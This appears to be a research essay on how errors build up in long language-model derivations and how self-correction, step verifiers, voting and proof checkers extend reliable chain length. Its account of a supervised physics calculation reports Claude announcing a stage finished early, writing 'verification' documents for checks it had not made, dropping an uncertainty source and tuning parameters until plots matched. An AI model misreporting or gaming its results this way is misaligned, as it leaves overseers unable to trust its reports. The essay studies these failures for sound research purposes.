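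The ordinary models mostly had the ability to correct themselves but did not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced their blind spot by 89 percent. Tsui attributes the problem to the examples used in post-training. A typical example for ordinary models contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while typical reasoning traces contain dozens. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76 percent, including on mathematics, although almost none of the traces were mathematical.

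Recent models still favour their own work in other ways. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. But it measured ratings, not error correction, and a model that overrates its own text can still find an arithmetic slip in it.

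### Errors that models make themselves

Inserted errors are convenient because the researcher knows where they are, but they may be unusually easy to find. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared to come from a user, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Too much trust in their own text therefore does not explain why the models missed most of these errors.

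Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast between inserted errors and the models' own. They inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. In 55 to 78 percent of school problems, the R1 models' reasoning reached a wrong result but the final answer was still right. The models had corrected the error without mentioning it. This also happened when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not just solving the problem again. The reported figures imply that when the reasoning went wrong without an inserted error, the final answer was right in only 0 to 11 percent of cases.

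Much of what looks like checking in a chain of thought doesn't change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what eight reasoning models do after they first write down a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90 percent of the rechecks confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rechecking used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. These figures exclude corrections made before the first possible answer, which is when most of the useful corrections in a long derivation would have to happen.

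Changes of approach do not have that limitation, because they can occur anywhere in a chain. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found them in about 6 percent of more than a million chains, and accuracy was usually lower in those chains. This doesn't prove that changing approach does harm, since a model probably does it more often on problems that are hard for it. Telling a model to reconsider when its token probabilities showed high uncertainty improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points. The study used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about leading models.

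Reasoning training may also help much less outside step-by-step problems. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked at chains with at least one detected failure. Reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but ordinary models did better on one logic test. Some of these recoveries may be luck. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) put faults into the tools that agents use. Reasoning models noticed the faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no better.

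The high recovery rates for inserted errors and the low ones for natural errors can be reconciled because the studies sample different errors. If a model makes a slip and soon fixes it, the chain ends correctly, and a study of wrong results leaves the slip out. The errors that survive are mostly ones the model could not find. Studies of surviving errors therefore underestimate r, while experiments that insert slips like 3 + 4 = 6 probably overestimate it. The true value lies somewhere between and must vary greatly from one error to another.

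### Early errors and late errors

Researchers disagree about where in a chain an error does the most damage. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues argue that early errors do. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write the first step of its solution to a competition problem, then made it answer immediately. The full chain ended correctly 79.7 percent of the time when the immediate answer was right and 39.7 percent when it was wrong. The gap remained among problems of similar difficulty.

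But the immediate answer can be wrong even when the first step is correct, because the step may be incomplete. Line 1 of the pendulum derivation is correct, for example, yet nobody could work out the period from it without doing the rest. In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues took a model's correct final write-up, changed the result by 1 or 10, and gave it back as the "first step" of a new chain. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 28.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 100 to 78.7 percent for Qwen3-235B. This experiment tests whether a model will overrule a nearly complete solution, rather than whether it will correct a slip in line 1.

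Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found the opposite: later errors were more likely than earlier ones to make the final answer wrong. They inserted wrong numbers or symbols at different points in correct chains and had the model continue from there. Their models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and no reasoning training, and one of their two problem sets needs only two to eight steps per problem.

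Liao's first experiment compares whole approaches to a problem and measures how well the start predicts the outcome, while Zhang's changes one line of a sound solution. The two-state formula predicts Zhang's result even if every error is equally serious. If r is 20 percent, an error with ten steps left survives in 11 percent of chains, and an error with one step left survives in 80 percent. But extra steps don't help if the model started with the wrong approach and never rechecks it.

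Von Recum and colleagues also inserted single wrong steps into correct chains, but found that early ones did more harm, which fits this explanation less well. One likely reason is that a reasoning model can write as much as it needs after a late error. The chains were on average 68 percent longer than the originals when the wrong step came 90 percent of the way through, and 41 percent longer when it came 10 percent of the way through. An early error also has less correct work before it to contradict it. The effect of position was small, because most models recovered wherever the error was.

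A better test would use errors the model made itself. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes one that keeps the first 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent of a model's wrong solution, and has the model continue 32 times from each point. The accuracy at each point indicates how quickly it becomes hard to recover from a wrong solution.

### Detectable and hidden errors

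Whether a model catches its own error probably depends more on the kind of error than on its position in the derivation. A model can detect an error without outside feedback if the error conflicts with something else in the derivation or something the model already knows. For example, if a model mistakenly writes a pendulum's period as T = 2π√(g/L), the right-hand side has units of one over seconds, so it cannot be a time. A lost factor of 2 leaves the units intact, but a second derivation from conservation of energy would give a different result.

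A model can sometimes catch a formula used outside its range by checking a limiting case. If it has claimed that T = 2π√(L/g) holds for swings of any size, it can consider a pendulum with a rigid rod, released from almost straight up. The bob would stay near the top for a very long time before falling, but the formula gives the same period as for a tiny swing.

A plausible but false premise may produce no conflict at all. Suppose the pendulum is a uniform rod hanging from one end, and the model treats it as if all its mass were at the bottom. The algebra is consistent, the units are right, and the period grows with the rod's length, as it should. But the result is 2π√(L/g) instead of 2π√(2L/3g), which is 22 percent too long. Rechecking the algebra will only confirm it. The model needs to know that the distribution of mass matters. (A model may also say it has checked a result when it has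 not, but here even an honest check would fail.)

Yang, Lee and colleagues asked reasoning models to judge whether a passage of reasoning was useful for a given problem. The models easily recognised empty rambling and reasoning that addressed a different question. They had the most trouble with reasoning that addressed the right question but contained mistakes, and were much worse at judging it than at solving the problem themselves.

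Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, trained small models on physics problems, with a stronger model pointing out the first error in each solution. Even with this help, conceptual errors, such as applying a law where it doesn't hold, were harder to remove than calculation errors. In the best cases, the share of wrong answers with conceptual errors fell from 89.7 to 68.7 percent, while the share with calculation errors fell from 56.9 to 23.5 percent.

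A model's uncertainty may not reveal such errors either. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes failures in which a model stays uncertain throughout from "committed" failures, in which it settles on a wrong path early. The model's token probabilities near the start are the most useful for predicting a committed failure, and including later ones makes the prediction worse. Committed failures can also be systematic, in which case resampling appears to confirm the wrong answer.

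Hidden errors bring back the exponential decline that the two-state formula seemed to remove. If ε is again 2 percent and r is 20 percent, but one error in ten is hidden and the model never repairs it, hidden errors occur at a rate of 0.2 percent per step. The chance of being right after 200 steps is then about 61 percent, compared with 91 percent without hidden errors, and after 1,000 steps it is 12 percent. The 50 percent horizon is about 300 steps, compared with about 35 for a model that repairs nothing. Self-correction makes the horizon almost nine times as long, but getting better at finding the detectable errors would hardly extend it further.

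Filtering training data may make hidden errors more common by removing facts that would contradict a false premise. It may also make systematic errors more common. None of these experiments used a filtered model. A harmless test would be to train a model without texts about rotating bodies and check whether it still detects the error of treating a swinging rod as a point mass.

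## Checking each step and retrying

A verifier outside the model may catch an error that the model misses. The verifier can be anything that accepts or rejects a step or a result, such as a proof checker, a laboratory test, a person or another model. How much work it saves depends largely on whether it checks every step or only the final result.

### Starting again or retrying one step

Suppose a model gets a fraction ε of steps wrong, say 5 percent, and the verifier never makes a mistake. If the verifier checks only the final result of an n-step chain, the model has to start over after each rejection. It then needs 1/(1 − ε)ⁿ complete runs on average, which grows exponentially with n. If the verifier checks every step, the model can keep the steps that passed and rewrite only the one that failed. It then needs an average of 1/(1 − ε) attempts per step, or n/(1 − ε) in total, which is proportional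 to n.

| Chain length | Chance that one run is right | Steps written when every failure means starting again | Steps written when the model retries only the failed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 56 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 17,000 | 105 |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 5.7 million | 211 |

Starting again also discards partial successes. Liu and colleagues give the example of two problems, each of which a model solves half the time. With two complete runs, the chance that at least one run solves both problems is 44 percent. The chance rises to 56 percent if the two solutions can come from different runs.

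### A bound for imperfect verifiers

Real verifiers make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues proved how reliable a chain is when they do. In their procedure, the model writes a candidate for the next step and the verifier accepts or rejects it. The first accepted candidate joins the chain, and nobody revisits it. If the verifier rejects R candidates in a row, the whole run ends in failure. The chance that the run finishes with every step right is at least

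[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

N is the number of steps and R is the maximum number of attempts at each. The rejection rate ρ is an upper limit on the chance that the verifier rejects a single candidate, whether right or wrong. The accepted-state error α is an upper limit on the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong. Both rates assume that everything earlier in the chain is right. The chance of R rejections in a row is at most ρᴿ, so the first factor is a lower limit on the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate within R attempts. The second is a lower limit on the chance that the accepted candidate is correct. The steps may influence one another, but repeated attempts at the same step must be independent.

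Liu and colleagues illustrate the bound with made-up rates for a chain of 100 steps. The verifier rejects half of all candidates, the model gets up to 12 attempts per step, and 0.02 percent of accepted steps are wrong. The chance that all 12 attempts at a given step are rejected is 1 in 4,096, and the whole chain succeeds more than 95.6 percent of the time. The chain takes fewer than 200 attempts on average, out of a maximum of 1,200. If the rejected candidates were all wrong, a model without the verifier would get all 100 steps right about once in 10³⁰ runs.

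The limit R can grow very slowly with chain length. In this example, a chain ten times as long needs only three or four more attempts per step to keep the same risk of running out of attempts. But α has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. To guarantee a success rate of 1 − δ, α must be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For a 95 percent success rate, this limit is about 0.5 percent for 10 steps, 0.05 percent for 100 and 0.005 percent for 1,000.

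Extra attempts do not lower α. Suppose a model gets a difficult step right 60 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 95 percent of right candidates and 10 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, 57 right ones and 4 wrong ones pass, so 6.6 percent of accepted candidates are wrong. This rate is the same whether a candidate passes on the first attempt or the fiftieth. Even with unlimited retries, a chain of 100 such steps would succeed about once in 900 runs.

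With unlimited retries the bound becomes (1 − α)ᴺ, which is the formula for an unchecked chain with α in place of ε. Retrying therefore protects a run from rejected steps but not from wrong steps that the verifier lets through, and those accumulate exponentially as before. (The bound describes the worst case. A system that later repairs a wrongly accepted step can do better.)

The verifier also has to check everything the model carries forward. If it checks only an extracted answer, the reasoning kept with it may still contain errors. A correct answer can also lack information that later steps need. A model that keeps T = 2π√(L/g) but drops the condition that the swing is small may later apply the formula to a large swing.

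Retrying doesn't help with a step the model never gets right. In arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8 percent of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98 percent within 32 attempts. On base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits, it solved none in 32 attempts. Each attempt was a complete answer rather than a single checked step, so these results don't test the bound itself, but they show how much the value of retrying depends on the task.

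### A million steps by voting

The longest error-free chain on record was produced without a verifier that knew the right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Models that wrote out the whole solution had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

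MAKER makes a separate request to a model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. The system asks repeatedly until one reply has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all of its wrong replies are the same (the worst case), the right reply wins with probability

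pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, which got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. Without voting, it would have made about a thousand errors over the full solution. With k = 3, the formula gives a chance of about one in a billion that a wrong move wins a given vote, and about one in a thousand that a wrong move wins any of the million votes. The actual run contained no errors. The k needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the chain.

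Voting keeps collecting replies after the first plausible one, unlike the retry procedure of Liu and colleagues. Comparing replies can lower α, which retrying until something passes cannot do. But voting works only if the right reply is more common than any particular wrong one at every step. Where a model usually repeats the same wrong move, voting favours that move, and raising k makes it more likely to win.

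To avoid such repeated errors, Meyerson and colleagues discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the reasoning in them had often gone wrong. The error rate was around 10 percent for replies longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding the long and misformatted replies hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

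The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplies the strategy, so the model never has to choose one. All the information needed for the next move fits into a few lines, every move is about equally easy, and the system can compare two replies by exact match. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two independent runs never got the same move wrong, so the errors were largely random.

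Most scientific derivations lack at least some of these advantages. Two correct lines of algebra can look different, and a derivation may depend on one hard step where most replies make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task, and that nobody knows which problems can be divided into such small steps. They report promising first results with a version that also divides up the task itself, but so far only on multiplying large numbers.

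### How well models judge steps

Outside puzzles of this kind, the obvious verifier is another language model. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models as verifiers on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps and found 42 percent of them wrong, counting as wrong every step that relied on an earlier error. The last column of the table follows from the other two and that 42 percent.

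| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Share of accepted steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 40% |

The weaker models accepted nearly everything, so a retry procedure that used them would hardly ever retry. GPT-5 was the best verifier. Its scores on whole solutions imply that it accepted 46 of the 200 solutions, and 10 of those 46 contained an error.

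The accepted-state error of 14 percent, which would give a 50 percent horizon of only 5 steps, is too pessimistic for most derivations. It includes inherited errors, and it was measured on problems so hard that the models writing the solutions made many mistakes. If only 1 percent of steps were wrong and GPT-5 judged them as well as it judged these, about 0.23 percent of the steps it accepted would be wrong, and the horizon would be about 300 steps instead of 69. A verifier like GPT-5 makes the horizon a little over four times as long for a model that seldom errs.

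The gain may be smaller in practice, because better models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were easier to spot than those of the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whichever of the three models did the checking. Verifiers can also miss serious errors. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. An open model acting as verifier accepted this step.

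Letting a verifier reason for longer helped considerably. A majority vote among 4 to 16 quick judgments by the small model GPT-OSS-20B did not, probably because the model missed the same flaws almost every time. On most problems, the three models that wrote the solutions judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right when writing them. All of the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better verifiers.

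### Errors inherited from earlier steps

Once a verifier has accepted a wrong step, it may have no reason to reject the steps that follow. Suppose a problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, makes a slip in the algebra, and arrives at 5x = 9x − 20. The next line, x = 5, follows from that equation, although the right answer is 14. A verifier that reads the whole solution at once can easily accept x = 5 because it agrees with the line before.

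*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called ARES that checks each claim using only the earlier claims it has judged sound. A language model estimates how likely a claim is to follow from these premises. If the estimate is 80 percent, ARES keeps the claim as a premise for later steps in 80 percent of its passes through the chain and leaves it out of the rest. Each claim's final score is the average of its estimates over all passes. A claim that depends on a doubtful earlier claim gets a low score, because the premise it needs is usually missing.

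ARES guarantees that, for a chain of 50 claims, about 380 passes are enough to bring every score within 0.1 of its exact value with 95 percent probability. But the exact value is only the score that the same language model would give after infinitely many passes. Like retrying, extra passes don't make the model's judgments more accurate. If its judgment that a claim follows is wrong, more passes only measure that wrong judgment more precisely. ARES also takes the reliability of the starting premises as given, so it cannot detect a false premise.

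Weiqiu You and colleagues tested ARES on artificial chains in which one missing rule made every later step wrong. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms, was 90.3 percent, and the next best method scored 62.7. On PRMBench, a set of mathematics solutions with errors inserted, ARES scored 64.0 percent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while asking the same model to judge the whole solution scored 64.3. ARES therefore seems useful mainly where one early error makes a long stretch of otherwise valid reasoning wrong.

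### Proofs that a computer checked

Mathematics has verifiers with an α close to zero. Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, has a small core program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In the autumn of 2026, Lean accepted AI-written proofs of several famous conjectures.

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. Models had found at least two long chains of reasoning to the same theorem. As Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorem concerns the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a square table of numbers. The closely related determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table, but the proofs show that the permanent needs more. The two companies' lower bounds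 on the number of operations differ, and 张 (2026), in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, notes that the arguments share some ideas but differ at key points.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof fills a 70-page paper and that its Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Lines of Lean don't correspond exactly to steps, since some only state definitions and others stand for hundreds of elementary inferences. As a rough comparison, though, an unchecked chain of 73,000 steps would need an error rate below about one in 100,000 per step to have an even chance of being right. If a checker rejected every wrong step and the model could retry, a model that errs on 1 percent of steps could finish in about 74,000 attempts.

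OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can achieve even a slightly better approximation than the standard method, unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof had a Lean certificate before anyone understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Human readers could hardly judge the argument, so the certificate was the main evidence that it was right.

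Only some of the 372 results in the same release had Lean versions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of selected results, marks which ones have them and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". The same model produced both kinds, so the difference in confidence comes from checking with Lean.

These proofs are strong evidence that models can complete long derivations. They are weaker evidence about how often models succeed, because published proofs leave out failed attempts. They also don't show that Lean guided the search, since Claude may have found the main argument in ordinary mathematical prose and translated it afterwards. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. That check requires reading a small number of definitions instead of 73,000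 lines.

### Steps that no proof checker covers

Lean can check what follows from assumptions, but much of an empirical derivation consists of choosing the assumptions. For example, Lean could confirm that a pendulum obeying θ″ = −(g/L)θ has a period of 2π√(L/g), but not that a real pendulum obeys that equation.

One difficulty is the approximation that replaces sin θ with θ. Lean can verify a bound on the error, but whether the error is small enough depends on what the result is for. For a swing of 10 degrees to either side, the true period is about 0.2 percent longer than the formula gives. That is fine for a school experiment, but it would make a clock lose nearly three minutes a day. For a swing of 60 degrees to either side, the error is about 7 percent.

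A proof checker such as Lean also can't catch a poor modelling choice. If a derivation treats a swinging rod as a point mass, Lean would accept every line that follows, even though the resulting period is wrong. It can't catch a wrong measured constant either. If a language model writes 8.91 instead of 9.81 metres per second squared for g, the units are still right and the algebra still works, but the period comes out about 5 percent too long. Only a measurement, or a trustworthy table of measurements, can reveal the mistake.

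Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem takes the division into steps and the standard of correctness as given. They note that open-ended tasks may need their own checks before the theorem applies.

Experiments can serve as verifiers, but they usually test a conclusion instead of a step. A stopwatch may show that the predicted period is wrong without showing which of the six lines is at fault. The person doing the derivation is then back to checking only final results, where the cost grows exponentially with length. Experiments also take time and have limited precision. A measurement accurate to 1 percent cannot detect the error from a 10-degree swing, so a small mistake passes and becomes a premise for whatever comes next. (Physicists can also compare a calculation with a second one that uses a different method, if there is one.)

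Even a few tests along the way help a great deal. With an error rate of 5 percent per step and one perfectly reliable test at the end of a 60-step chain, a model would have to write about 1,300 steps and run 22 tests on average before it succeeded. With a reliable test after every tenth step, it would write about 100 steps and run 10 tests. A derivation with measurable intermediate results is therefore much easier than one of the same length in which only the last line makes a testable prediction.

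Formal tools can also reduce the number of steps in an empirical derivation where errors could go uncaught. If 50 of the 60 steps are algebra that a computer can check, only the other 10, which are approximations, modelling choices and constants, can still make the result wrong. At the same error rate, the chance of success in a single run rises from about 5 percent to 60 percent. Counting all 60 steps would therefore greatly overstate how well the derivation's length keeps a model from deriving a filtered fact.

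## Where scientific derivations go wrong

How much a proof checker helps with an empirical derivation depends on which kinds of steps models get wrong. One physicist studied this by supervising a research calculation from start to finish, and several teams have sorted wrong answers to physics problems by type. The teams' results need careful interpretation because many of the answers marked wrong were right.

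### Five kinds of step

A derivation in physics contains at least five kinds of step, and the pendulum example has all of them. Choosing a model means deciding what to leave out, here the size of the bob, the weight of the string and the effect of the air. Approximating means replacing an exact expression with a simpler one, such as sin θ with θ. Algebra leads from the equation of motion to T = 2π√(L/g). Fixing conventions means making arbitrary choices that must stay the same throughout, such as whether to measure frequency in radians or cycles per second. Numerical evaluation turns the formula into a number, about 2.01 seconds for a string one metre long.

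A derivation can go wrong by mixing conventions that are each valid on their own. The ω in the pendulum derivation is in radians per second, so someone who takes it for cycles per second and calculates 1/ω gets the wrong period, 0.32 seconds. Quantum field theory, the physics of elementary particles, has many such conventions. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, generated more than 2,500 practice problems on the subject. They had to standardise conventions such as the signs given to time and space so that every valid derivation would produce the same number.

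Woodward and colleagues also distinguish domain difficulty from operational difficulty. Domain difficulty is the depth of background knowledge a topic requires. Operational difficulty comes from long derivations, awkward mathematics and having many constraints to keep track of, which remain hard even for someone who understands the topic perfectly. The argument from long derivations is mostly about operational difficulty, whereas filtering the training data mostly adds domain difficulty.

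### A supervised calculation in particle physics

In March 2026 Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, described guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation he was confident he could do himself. Physicists use a number called the C-parameter to describe the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, and the task was to correct the prediction there.

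Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions and did not edit files or paste in his own calculations. Three language models drafted plans, which he had them merge into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved the result of each task in a separate file and looked up earlier results when it needed them. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours, although Claude announced that the first stage was finished after 7 of that stage's 14 tasks. Within three days it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots.

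The most serious fault was in the central factorisation formula, which splits a prediction into separate factors, for instance one for the narrow jets of particles and one for the low-energy radiation around them. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later results followed from it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to establish that it was the problem. He then told Claude which part was wrong and to derive a new factor for the jets from first principles, which Claude did correctly.

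Claude also reported checks that it had not made. It wrote "verification" documents when asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with known results, but these contained coefficients that were not in the paper. When asked for a plot with an uncertainty band, it left out one source of uncertainty because the variations seemed too large, and then smoothed the curve. In other places it adjusted parameters until the plots matched. Claude also stated in the draft, without derivation, that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to its energy. When it worked this out properly, it found that the change was quadratic in one component of the radiation's momentum.

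Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, and they caught many errors. In a few places, though, all three models missed the same terms. None of them correctly applied MS-bar subtraction, a convention for removing the infinities in such calculations along with certain constants, which left a stray log(4π) in the result. Claude also kept going back to textbook conventions, even after writing down the different ones the project used.

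Standard tests in the field each exposed further mistakes in the equations or the code. One checks that the prediction does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce to organise the calculation. Another checks that the new formula, expanded term by term, reproduces known results. Claude did not think of running these tests, but it carried out each one in about five minutes when Schwartz named it.

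The finished paper, which contains a new factorisation theorem, took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that he and a second-year graduate student would have needed one to two years. This is a single project with a model that is now a year old, and he did not count steps, so it can't be used to estimate ε, but it provides an unusually detailed record of which steps failed. Schwartz lists basic calculus and algebra among Claude's strengths. The serious mistakes were in the choice of formula, in conventions and in assertions that nobody had derived.

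### One early error and many small ones

An error in a central formula can make many more results wrong than scattered slips do, even when the error count is the same. If each of 102 tasks has an independent 1 percent chance of a slip, a run contains about one slip on average, and 36 percent of runs contain none. A slip in a late plotting task spoils one plot. But if a model gets an early formula wrong and does everything after it perfectly, nearly every result is wrong, although someone who grades each task by whether it follows from the earlier ones still finds only one error in 102.

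As with other inherited errors, checking the later tasks line by line will not reveal the wrong formula. But the formula affects everything downstream, so comparing almost any final result with independent data should show a discrepancy. Scattered slips affect only the results that depend on them, so finding them all takes many separate tests.

The adjusted plots did so much harm because a mismatch with Claude's simulation of the collisions was the best available sign of an earlier error. Tuning a parameter until the curves agreed removed that sign but left the error in place. False reports of verification have a similar effect on the retry bound, because a verifier that approves every step leaves the accepted-state error α equal to ε.

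Once Schwartz had found the fault, a single instruction was enough to repair it. The project needed him to diagnose the fault, which required knowing what a correct formula in this area looks like. Someone trying to obtain a filtered fact would usually lack that knowledge, and so could not tell the model which line to redo.

### Error types on physics tests

Larger collections of wrong answers show errors at the same steps. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 11,586 problems from the training materials of Chinese physics olympiad contestants. Most problems include diagrams, and the answers are formulas, numbers or short conclusions rather than multiple choice. The best model, Grok-4.2, answered 33.7 percent correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 28.1 percent. Prize-winning students scored 48.5 percent, based on the best attempt among two or three students for each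 problem.

Three language models also split each solution into its key steps and graded them. Claude Opus 4.6 made its first error at step 2.48 on average, and the weaker open models made theirs at around step 1.4. These averages don't give an error rate without the number of steps. If a derivation has four steps and the first error is equally likely to fall on any of them, its average position is 2.5, however rarely the model fails. In at most 7.8 percent of failures, every step but the last was right, so the first error seldom came at the end.

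Xu and colleagues then sorted 100 of Claude's wrong answers by type of error. Nearly two thirds of the failures came from setting up the problem. The model misread the physical situation in 31 percent of the answers, applied the wrong law or applied a law where it does not hold in 25 percent, and misread the geometry in 8 percent. Algebra errors accounted for 18 percent, unfinished derivations for 13 percent and arithmetic errors for 6 percent.

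A separate experiment supports the smaller share for calculation. With a Python interpreter, Claude's score rose by 15 points on a sample of 400 problems. If Claude fails on 72 percent of problems and about a quarter of these failures are algebra or arithmetic errors, removing all such errors would add about 17 points. The two figures agree partly by luck, because the sample contained extra problems with numerical answers. However, written hints about the solution changed the accuracy of six models by half a point at most, which is surprising if choosing the right principle is the main difficulty. The hints may not have addressed what the models had misread.

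*PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses research tasks instead of contest problems, based on 100 theoretical papers from *Physical Review Letters*. Six models attempted the tasks with a code interpreter, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 44 out of 100. GPT-5 judged the answers and assigned each failed subtask to one of four error types.

| Type of error | What it covers | Share of errors for most models |
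|---|---|---|
| Conceptual or formula | Choosing an unsuitable physical model or formula | 45–55% |
| Calculation | Mistakes in algebra or arithmetic | 20–30% |
| Derivation | Invalid steps, such as invented formulas or unjustified assumptions | 8–13% |
| Incomplete | Missing or partial answers | Most of the rest |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, with 64 percent of its errors classed as incomplete. In many of these cases, it repeatedly restarted the derivation, adding unsupported assumptions to keep the argument consistent.

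Calculation accounts for a similar share of errors on the two tests, at 24 percent for Claude on PhysElite and 20 to 30 percent for most models on PRL-Bench. But PRL-Bench cannot be used to measure how errors build up because, unlike LongCoT, it avoids making each subtask depend on the one before, so that an early mistake does not lower the rest of the score.

### Many of the errors were not the models' own

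Both classifications assume that an answer marked wrong is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues at Yale (2026) tested that assumption on six other physics benchmarks. They had physicists examine the problems, the reference answers and GPT-5.6-Sol's responses, and attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the benchmarks, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model.

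Some of the grading errors were trivial. For the tension in a rope around three balls, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Other problems could not be answered. One was to find how long an electron took to reach a detector, with three options but no distance or speed given. The model replied that nobody could determine the answer, and the grader marked this wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

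The auditors then dropped or repaired the flawed questions and ran the models again. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average score per attempt. The last column is calculated from the two scores. If every problem took n steps, the 50 percent horizon would be n ln(0.5)/ln(score), so the ratio of the two horizons does not depend on n.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Growth of the implied horizon |
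|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 times |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 37 times |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 2.3 times |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 3.1 times |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 3.6 times |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 8.5 times |

An estimate of ε from an uncorrected benchmark can therefore be badly wrong. If C is the chance that the model's answer is right and b is the share of right answers marked wrong, the measured score is C(1 − b). If b is 40 percent, a model that never makes a mistake scores 60 percent. That score looks like an error rate of 5 percent per step on ten-step problems and 2.5 percent on twenty-step problems. Testing at several lengths would help separate grading errors from a real ε, because grading errors lower scores at every length, while a real ε makes scores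 fall as length increases. The running-sum and logic experiments largely avoid this problem because a program computes the right answers.

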